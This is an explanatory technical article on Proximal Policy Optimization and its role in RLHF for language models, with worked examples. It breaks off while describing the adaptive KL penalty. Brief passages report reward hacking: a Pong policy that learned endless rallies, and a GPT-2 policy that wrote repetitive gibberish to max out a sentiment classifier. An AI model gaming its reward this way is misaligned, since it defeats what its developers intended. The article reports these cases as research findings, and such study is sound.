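# Proximal Policy Optimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

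## Language models, reward models and policy gradients

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It improves a decision-making program by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. PPO later became the best-known optimizer for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of its responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

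### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit.

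Reinforcement learning has its own words for this. The state s_t is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action a_t is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, so the language model already is a policy, and nobody has to build a separate one. It carries the symbol π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

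π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(a_1 | s_1) · π_θ(a_2 | s_2) · … · π_θ(a_T | s_T)

In most reinforcement learning problems, the learner can only discover an action's consequences by trying it. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat, which can switch a heater on but doesn't control how fast the room warms. In text generation, by contrast, the next state is just the old state with one token added, so for a given prompt all the randomness comes from how the model samples tokens.

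The difficulty is the reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formalizes this setup as a Markov decision process in which every token earns zero except the end-of-sequence token, which earns the score of the complete response. A 300-token answer therefore produces 299 zeros and one score. A reward for each token would be more informative, but it is hard to say what a word like "the" contributed to a good answer, and *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) notes that such rewards are often difficult, costly or even infeasible to define.

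Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but RLHF normally does not, because its single reward comes at the end of the response and a discount would only penalize tokens for appearing early. The single reward is also why many implementations treat the whole response as one action. PPO still treats each token as a separate action, to try to assign credit to each one.

### The starting model

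Reinforcement learning needs a policy that sometimes does well, or there is nothing to reinforce. A base model, trained only on web text, is a poor starting policy. When asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning repairs this by imitation. Developers gather prompts with good responses (demonstrations) and train the model to give the demonstrated tokens a high probability. For one demonstration the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

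L_SFT(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

with the sum running over the tokens of the response. This is the loss of the original web-text training, except that the prompt's tokens do not count, so the model learns to answer and not to write users' questions. The updates are also gentler. For OLMo 2, an open model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Demonstration sets have grown: Lambert's account has about 10,000 examples, mainly human-written, around the time of ChatGPT's release, and about a million, mainly synthetic, in the later open recipe Tülu 3.

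Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of course slides, lists two drawbacks of learning from demonstrations alone, which are that the learner cannot outperform the demonstrator and cannot improve through practice. The loss also raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator wrote, and the demonstrations include no examples of what to avoid. The fine-tuned model is therefore used as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, is usually kept to measure how far the policy drifts.

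### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or grade one on a consistent scale. The standard training data for a reward model therefore consist of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred.

To turn such labels into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons, and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for reward models trained on pairs. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Take the strength of a response to be the exponential of its score r(x, y), and let u = r(x, y_1) and v = r(x, y_2) be the scores of two responses. The probability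 that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is then

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = e^u / (e^u + e^v) = σ(u − v)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If a reward model scores "Hello" at 2.0 and "Hi" at 1.0 for a prompt that asks for a one-word greeting, the predicted probability that a person prefers "Hello" is σ(2.0 − 1.0), or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction, so a higher score on one prompt than on another is not evidence of a better answer.

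Training chooses the reward model's weights to make the observed labels probable. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss for a single comparison is

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the person chose "Hello", the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose "Hi", it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap. If 73% of many labelers chose "Hello", the average loss would be smallest at a gap of about 1.0. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better they think it is, so a trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a wide gap.

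The reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer that converts its internal representation of the last token into a single number. Lambert reports that developers commonly train it for only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. Lambert also calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, but it makes strong assumptions. Giving each response a single score forces preferences into a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual choices differ. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, and it combines accuracy, tone and length into one number.

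### The policy gradient

With a reward model in hand, the aim is to find weights θ that make the average reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x comes from a set of prompts, y comes from the policy π_θ, and R(x, y) is the reward for the complete response. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. For one prompt, J is a sum over all possible responses, and differentiating it gives

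∇J(θ) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

The sum has far too many terms to compute. Nor can sampling estimate it in this form, because ∇π_θ is not a probability distribution to draw from. A rule of calculus removes the obstacle. The derivative of log u is 1/u times the derivative of u, so ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ. This is the log-derivative identity, and substituting it gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

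Now the expression is an average over the policy's own responses, and a batch of samples can estimate it. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

This is the simplest form of the policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it, REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Each term ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the sampled token more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same terms, but here the tokens come from the model itself and each term is multiplied by the reward. A large positive reward therefore produces a large update toward the response, and a negative reward produces an update away from it. The formula doesn't contain the gradient of R, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a program that checks an answer.

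Programmers implement the update by minimizing a "loss" of −R log π_θ. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial warns that this loss has the right gradient only at the weights that generated the data, and that it does not measure performance. The loss can fall without limit while the policy gets worse.

### Baselines and advantages

The estimate is correct on average and very noisy. To see why, return to the two greetings and let the policy have a single weight θ, with σ(θ) as the probability of "Hello", currently 50%. The term ∇log π_θ is then +0.5 for "Hello" and −0.5 for "Hi". One sampled response gives one of these estimates of the gradient:

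| Reward for "Hello" and "Hi" | Estimate if the sample is "Hello" | Estimate if the sample is "Hi" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 12.0 and 11.0 | +6.00 | −5.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 (after subtracting the mean, 1.5 or 11.5) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The true gradient is +0.25 in every row: "Hello" should become slightly more likely. With raw rewards, though, a sample of "Hi" produces a push towards "Hi", the worse response, simply because its score is positive. Adding 10 to both scores, which changes nothing about the preferences they express, makes the noise many times larger. Subtracting the mean reward removes it. (It vanishes completely only because the example is so symmetrical. In practice it shrinks.)

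The number subtracted is a baseline, b. It leaves the expected gradient alone because probabilities always sum to one:

E[b ∇log π_θ(a | s)] = b Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The proof requires that the baseline b not depend on the sampled action. It may depend on the state, and a good baseline does. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* that a raw reward mixes the quality of the action with the quality of the state, so a good action in a bad state may earn about as much reward as a bad action in a good state. Some prompts, for example, get high scores whatever the model writes. Simple choices of b are the average reward over the batch and the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

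A more ambitious choice is the value function V(s), the reward to be expected from a given state onward. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) the value of a partly written response is the final reward that the policy would earn on average if it continued from there. Write Q(s, a) for the same expectation once the next token is a. The advantage of that token is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

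which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. Putting A in place of R leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Because a token's only effect is to lengthen the text, its advantage is just the value after it minus the value before it, with the actual reward standing in for the value at the end. Suppose that the expected score is 1.5 at the prompt, 1.9 after a good first sentence and 0.8 after a second sentence with an error in it, and that the finished response scores 1.0. The three stretches of text have advantages of +0.4, −1.1 and +0.2. They add up to −0.5, the final score minus the initial expectation. An algorithm with a single baseline for the whole prompt would assign −0.5 to every token, the good first sentence included.

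Nobody knows these values exactly, so another network, the critic, estimates them, and its errors enter the gradient. The Stanford slides describe policy gradients as noisy even with a baseline, and recommend dense rewards and large batches. When a language model receives only one score per response, its rewards are not dense, so only large batches are an option.

### Entropy, divergence and whose samples count

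Two quantities describe what training does to the policy's probabilities. Entropy measures how undecided the policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

If "Hello" and "Hi" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.33, and it reaches zero when one token is certain. A policy with almost no entropy keeps producing the same text, so it has no new responses to learn from.

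The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) log [π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

If the reference model has the greetings at 50% each and the policy has them at 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two models gives a different result, 0.51. For whole responses the exact sum is intractable, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out, so developers average the log-ratio over sampled text. This estimate can be negative. For example, a single sample of "Hi" gives log 0.2, or −1.61. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward as a KL penalty.

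The derivation of the policy gradient also assumes that the responses come from the policy whose weights are being updated. Learning is on-policy when this holds, and off-policy when the responses come from a different policy, including an earlier version of the same model. (Lambert notes that writers on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for text from roughly the same edition of the model.) Under the strict definition, a batch of responses can be used for only one gradient step, because that step changes the weights. This is wasteful, since generating a response takes one pass through the network per token, while computing the probabilities of a finished response takes a single pass. Off-policy learning can reuse old responses, but it has to correct for the change in probabilities. Han and Hu describe typical training in 2026 as off-policy, partly because text generation and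 weight updates now often run at the same time.

The basic loop of RLHF, with the reward model already trained, runs in this order:

1. Sample: draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write a response to each.
2. Score: run the reward model on each finished response, deduct the KL penalty, and subtract a baseline to obtain advantages.
3. Update: change the weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
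4. Repeat with new prompts and the updated policy, often for thousands of batches or more, according to the reinforcement learning chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

PPO changes the third step, so that several updates can safely use the same batch.

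## How PPO updates a policy (2015 to 2017)

The plain policy gradient can use each batch of data for only one update, and it gives the direction in which to change the weights but not how far to change them. Too large a step can do lasting damage because the policy generates its own training data. A policy that starts writing nonsense has only that nonsense to train on, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays intact and later steps can correct a bad one.

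Taking several steps on the same batch saves samples, but it makes damaging updates more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They report that repeated steps on the ordinary policy gradient loss often produced destructively large updates. To reuse a batch, PPO corrects for how the policy has changed since it generated the samples, and discourages large changes before the next batch.

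### Learning from the old policy's samples

Let π_old be the policy that wrote the batch and π_θ the policy in training. They are identical at first and differ after one gradient step, so the batch no longer contains tokens in the proportions that π_θ would produce. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by weighting each sample:

E_{a∼π_θ}[A(s, a)] = Σ_a π_old(a | s) · [π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · A(s, a) = E_{a∼π_old}[ρ A(s, a)]

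The weight ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s) is the importance ratio. Suppose the old policy wrote "Hello" and "Hi" equally often, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, and the new policy would write "Hello" 60% of the time and "Hi" 40%. The new policy's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The unweighted average over the old samples is zero, but weighting them by their ratios, 1.2 and 0.8, gives the same 0.1 without requiring new samples.

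This identity covers one token in a given state. An exact correction for a token late in a response would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to it, and such products quickly become extreme: if each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 20. The usual compromise, which goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, keeps only the ratio of the current token. It gives the surrogate objective

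L(θ) = E_{π_old}[ρ_t A_t]

The surrogate L does not account for the new policy reaching different partial texts from the old one. This does no harm at the old weights. The derivative of ρ_t is ρ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), and ρ_t is 1 there, so the gradient of L is the ordinary policy gradient. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from the old ones, and L has no term that penalizes this movement. Raising the ratio of a token with a positive advantage always raises L, however large the ratio already is.

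### The trust region and its cost

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the error. If L sums the weighted advantages over an episode, discounting later steps by a factor γ, then

J(θ) − J(θ_old) ≥ L(θ) − C · max_s D_KL(π_old ‖ π_θ), with C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

The right-hand side is zero at the old policy, so any update that makes it positive must improve the true average reward. But C is so large that the guarantee allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage. With no discounting, as is normal in RLHF, C is infinite and the bound is useless. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a finite version for language models, in which the penalty grows roughly with the square of the maximum response length.

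Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm, therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit:

maximize L(θ) subject to E_s[D_KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)] ≤ δ

TRPO also departs from the theorem by constraining an average over states, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. TRPO is therefore based on the theorem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. It still worked well, training simulated robots to swim, hop and walk with δ = 0.01 throughout. A related method with a fixed penalty coefficient learned the easier tasks but never hopped or walked forward.

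Enforcing the limit requires second-order information, meaning information about curvature. At the old policy the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient alone gives no warning of how fast the divergence will grow. TRPO approximates the divergence by ½(θ − θ_old)ᵀF(θ − θ_old), where F, the Fisher matrix, has one row and one column for each weight of the network. If g is the gradient of L, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the resulting step as

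θ = θ_old + √(2δ / vᵀFv) · v, where v = F⁻¹g

For the network of 33,500 weights that TRPO trained on Atari video games, the matrix F has about 1.1 billion entries. For a language model with seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. TRPO never builds the matrix, because it finds v approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. A line search then shortens the step until it satisfies the limit.

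Sources disagree about how much computation this takes. Schulman, Levine and colleagues say the whole step takes only slightly more than computing a gradient, while *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) says it can take a lot because it needs several of those matrix products. The TRPO runs in the 2020 paper used ten conjugate gradient steps and reduced the computation by estimating F from a tenth of the data. The PPO paper also criticizes TRPO for being complicated and for not working with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the value function.

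### Clipping the ratio

PPO keeps the surrogate and drops the constraint. Its main version maximizes

L_CLIP(θ) = E_{π_old}[min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)]

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the setting that did best in 2017, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show how the formula works:

| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | clip(ρ)A | Minimum | Effect on the token |
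|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | gradient makes it more likely |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no gradient |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no gradient |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | gradient makes it less likely |

A good token that is already 30% more likely than before contributes no gradient, because clipping holds its term constant at 1.2 times its advantage. The gradient is also zero for a bad token that has already lost 30% of its probability.

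The bottom row, where a bad token has become more likely, shows why the formula needs the minimum. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that favours one token can also raise the probability of another. With clipping alone, the term would be a constant −1.2, which gives no gradient to correct the mistake. The minimum selects −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient can make the token less likely again. For the same reason, a good token whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 keeps its gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried PPO without the minimum, and it failed on every robot task they ran. The minimum also makes L_CLIP a pessimistic estimate, never higher than the plain surrogate.

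The 2017 paper also offers a version with a penalty in place of clipping:

L_KLPEN(θ) = E_{π_old}[ρ_t A_t − β D_KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)]

After each round, the algorithm measures the divergence. It halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. This penalty is separate from the KL penalty in RLHF, which measures the policy's total drift from the frozen reference model rather than its movement since the latest batch was collected.

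### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

All these formulas need an advantage for every token, and PPO obtains it with a critic. The critic's loss is the squared error (V(s_t) − V_target)², where the target is usually the reward that actually followed. If one network serves as both policy and critic, PPO maximizes a combined objective:

L_CLIP − c_1 · (V(s_t) − V_target)² + c_2 · H(π_θ)

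The last term is an entropy bonus that encourages the policy to keep trying alternatives. The 2017 Atari experiments set c_1 to 1 and c_2 to 0.01. The comparison on robot tasks used separate networks and no entropy bonus.

To turn the critic's predictions into advantages, PPO uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Its building block is the surprise at each step, which is the reward received plus the change in the critic's prediction:

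δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

(This δ_t is unrelated to TRPO's limit δ.) One could use δ_t alone as the advantage, or look two steps ahead with δ_t + γδ_{t+1}, or three, and so on to the end. GAE averages all these estimates, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), and the average simplifies to

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The earlier example of a response with an error in its second sentence shows what λ does. The predictions were 1.5, 1.9 and 0.8 and the final score was 1.0, so the surprises are +0.4, −1.1 and +0.2. If each stretch of text counts as one action and γ is 1, the advantages are:

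| λ | First sentence | Second sentence | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | −1.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.91 | +0.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.90 | +0.20 |

With λ = 0, the first sentence gets credit for raising the critic's prediction. That credit is right if the critic is right, but otherwise the gradient is biased, and more samples won't fix it. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus the prediction at the start of the stretch. A wrong prediction then acts only as a poor baseline, so the gradient is correct on average. But it is noisy, and the good first sentence is penalized for what came after it.

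In the GAE experiments, which trained simulated robots with TRPO, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly. The PPO experiments used 0.95. The simulated robots received a reward at every time step, each a hundredth of a second long, but a language model usually receives a score only at the end of its response. GAE gives little weight to the critic's prediction errors more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead, which is 20 tokens for λ = 0.95 without discounting. With that setting, the prediction error at the end of a 300-token response has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the first token's advantage estimate, so the estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

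### One round of training

A round of PPO runs as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the policy as π_old, use it to collect a batch, and store the probability it gave to each action.
2. Compute the advantages with the current critic.
3. Shuffle the batch into small portions (minibatches) and take a gradient step on each, for both the policy and the critic.
4. Go through the same batch again, for a set number of passes (epochs), and then discard it.

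The advantages have to be computed before the critic is updated. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues point out that if the critic had already fitted the new batch perfectly, its prediction errors would be zero and the policy would get no gradient. An implementation also has to distinguish a batch that stops in the middle of an episode from an episode that has truly ended. If the batch stops mid-episode, the critic's prediction replaces the missing rewards, whereas after a true ending the remaining value is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

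For the robot tasks, PPO collected 2,048 timesteps per batch, split them into minibatches of 64, and went through the whole batch ten times. This gave 320 gradient steps per batch, compared with one for the plain policy gradient. For Atari, eight copies of the game supplied 1,024 timesteps per batch, and three passes in minibatches of 256 gave 12 gradient steps.

On the first of these steps, π_θ and π_old are the same, so every ratio is 1. Clipping therefore has no effect, and the gradient of L_CLIP is the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can take effect only from the second step on, or when the samples are stale because other weights produced them. In RLHF, many developers take just one step per batch. The publisher Manning, in its summary of a chapter on these algorithms, notes that clipping often does little in that case, that the KL penalty provides most of the restraint on the policy,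 and that PPO is nearly a plain policy gradient.

### The 2017 benchmarks

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward. They trained a small network (two hidden layers of 64 units) for a million steps on each task. They used three random seeds per task, for a total of 21 runs per setting. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

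| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |

The unrestrained surrogate did worse than random on average because it did very badly on one task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The restrained versions differed much less from one another, and each was tested with only three seeds per task.

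"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) compared the clipped version with TRPO and four other methods, and the clipped version did better on almost all of the robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, while a more complicated algorithm called ACER won 18 and an ordinary actor-critic method, A2C, won one. By reward at the end of training, however, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. None of the tests involved language. The paper recommended PPO for its balance of simplicity, speed and sample efficiency.

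### How much of the gain came from clipping

Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's PPO code with the published algorithm and found nine additions that the paper barely described or left out. They include scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training, choosing the initial weights in a special way, and clipping the critic's predictions as well as the ratios. The TRPO code that served as the baseline had no such additions. To separate their effect from that of the algorithm, the team trained both algorithms with and without them, along with a version of PPO that had additions but no clipping. Each figure is the average reward of at least 80 trained policies:

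| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The largest effect of the additions was about two to four times that of switching between PPO and TRPO, depending on the task. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO. Much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from these additions to the code. Later work supports this. According to the economics survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 policies and traced most of the variation in results to three such choices, and Huang and colleagues listed 37 details that a programmer needs to reproduce PPO's Atari results. Language models start from pretrained weights,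 so special initial weights are irrelevant, but reward scaling and learning-rate schedules still apply.

The survey also reports that Engstrom and colleagues found PPO without clipping indistinguishable from the full algorithm, which overstates their result. On Walker2d, the unclipped version scored 13% lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Its tuned learning rates were also between 5 and 7.5 times smaller than those of standard PPO. The smaller rates probably explain why removing clipping badly hurt performance in 2017, when every version used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but was tolerable in 2020, when the unclipped version used a rate below 10⁻⁴. If so, clipping lets a developer use larger steps and worry less about tuning.

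Wang and colleagues proved that clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. A clipped token contributes no gradient, so it does nothing to move its probability ratio back into range, while gradients from other tokens continue to change the shared weights. In a count over a million samples, the conditions for pushing an out-of-range ratio even farther out held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

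Even a ratio that stays in the band doesn't limit the KL divergence, because the ratio covers only the sampled token. Suppose the old policy gave "Hello" 50% and "Hi" and "Hey" 25% each, and the new one gives "Hello" 50%, "Hi" 49.99% and "Hey" 0.01%. If the sampled token was "Hello", its ratio is 1. But the KL divergence is about 1.8, or 180 times TRPO's limit of 0.01, and it grows without bound as the new probability of "Hey" approaches zero.

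A token's probability ratio can be a poor guide to how much the policy has changed, and the large vocabularies of language models make this problem worse. Qi and colleagues point out that a token falling from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81 and is not clipped, even though 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. A token rising from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100, far outside the band, though very little probability has moved. The band also lets the probabilities of likely tokens change by more than those of rare ones, which tends to lower the policy's entropy. Qi and colleagues, among others, have since proposed replacements for ratio clipping.

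Still, clipping does restrain the policy. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.6 or removed clipping, ratios and divergences grew much larger and training failed on all their tasks. Engstrom and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO kept the average divergence between successive policies small, even when individual ratios went outside the clipping range. The two findings are consistent because an average can stay low while the most extreme values grow large.

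The 2017 argument still holds in two respects: importance ratios let PPO take many steps on one batch, and something must limit how far those steps go. The claim that clipping enforces a trust region has not held up. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the optimizer as much as on ε, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to monitor the approximate KL divergence during training even when clipping is on.

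## The first language models trained on human preferences (2017 to 2020)

When OpenAI tested PPO in 2017, a program computed the reward from a game's score or a simulator's physics. Such a program cannot grade a summary. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 replaced the programmed reward with one learned from human judgements. The researchers had to decide when to collect those judgements and how far to let the policy optimize a reward that was only an estimate.

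### Comparing clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the true score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip "in which better things happen". They could also declare a tie or decline to judge. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

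Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, the software sent people pairs of clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and a small reward model trained on the answers collected so far. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of the rewards for its steps. The team assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

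The team trained the robots with TRPO and the Atari policies with A2C, an actor-critic method. PPO, whose paper appeared a month later, went on to outperform A2C. The team chose policy gradient methods because they cope well with a reward function that changes during training, as a learned one does.

On eight robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels to nearly match the results of training on the true reward. On Atari games, they used 5,500 labels and got mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with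 no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 for five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

The labels were collected unevenly over training. For the robots, a quarter of them compared clips of an untrained policy. The labeling rate then fell in proportion to 1/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far, so it halved over the first two million steps. The early labels gave the policy a usable initial reward, and the later ones covered behaviour that the untrained policy never produced.

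When the team collected all the labels at the start, training went badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless, repetitive rallies. DeepMind's blog post on the study, *Learning through human feedback*, calls such behaviour reward hacking. The policy probably failed to learn to score because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained little evidence about winning. This experiment used synthetic labels computed from the true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The paper concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

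### PPO and GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to text, using PPO to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. The tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label users put on their own summaries.

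Labelers chose the best of four responses to each prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four items, so the probability of choosing response b is exp r(x, y_b) divided by the sum of the four exponentials.

Training used two million responses. Each round of PPO took a batch of 1,024 responses for the style tasks or 512 for summarization and made four gradient steps on it. That comes to about 2,000 rounds for style and 3,900 for summarization.

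### The KL penalty in the reward

The policy did not maximize the reward model's score r alone. Ziegler and colleagues followed earlier work on dialogue and music by Jaques and colleagues, and deducted a penalty for drifting from the original language model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the deduction is β times the KL divergence D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so β sets the exchange rate between score and drift. The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

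π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In the earlier example of two greetings, "Hello" scores 2.0, "Hi" scores 1.0, and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. The best policy writes "Hello" 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

The penalty combines two incentives, which become visible when the divergence is written out:

−β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = β H(π_θ) + β E[log π_ref(y | x)]

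The first term is an entropy bonus. The second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. An experiment showed that the second term is essential. The team trained a policy to write cheerful continuations, using an automatic sentiment classifier instead of human judgments. Without the penalty, every sample began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", and the classifier rated the text 99.97% positive. With only the entropy bonus, the samples were different but still gibberish.

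Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore fixed a target divergence and let β adapt:

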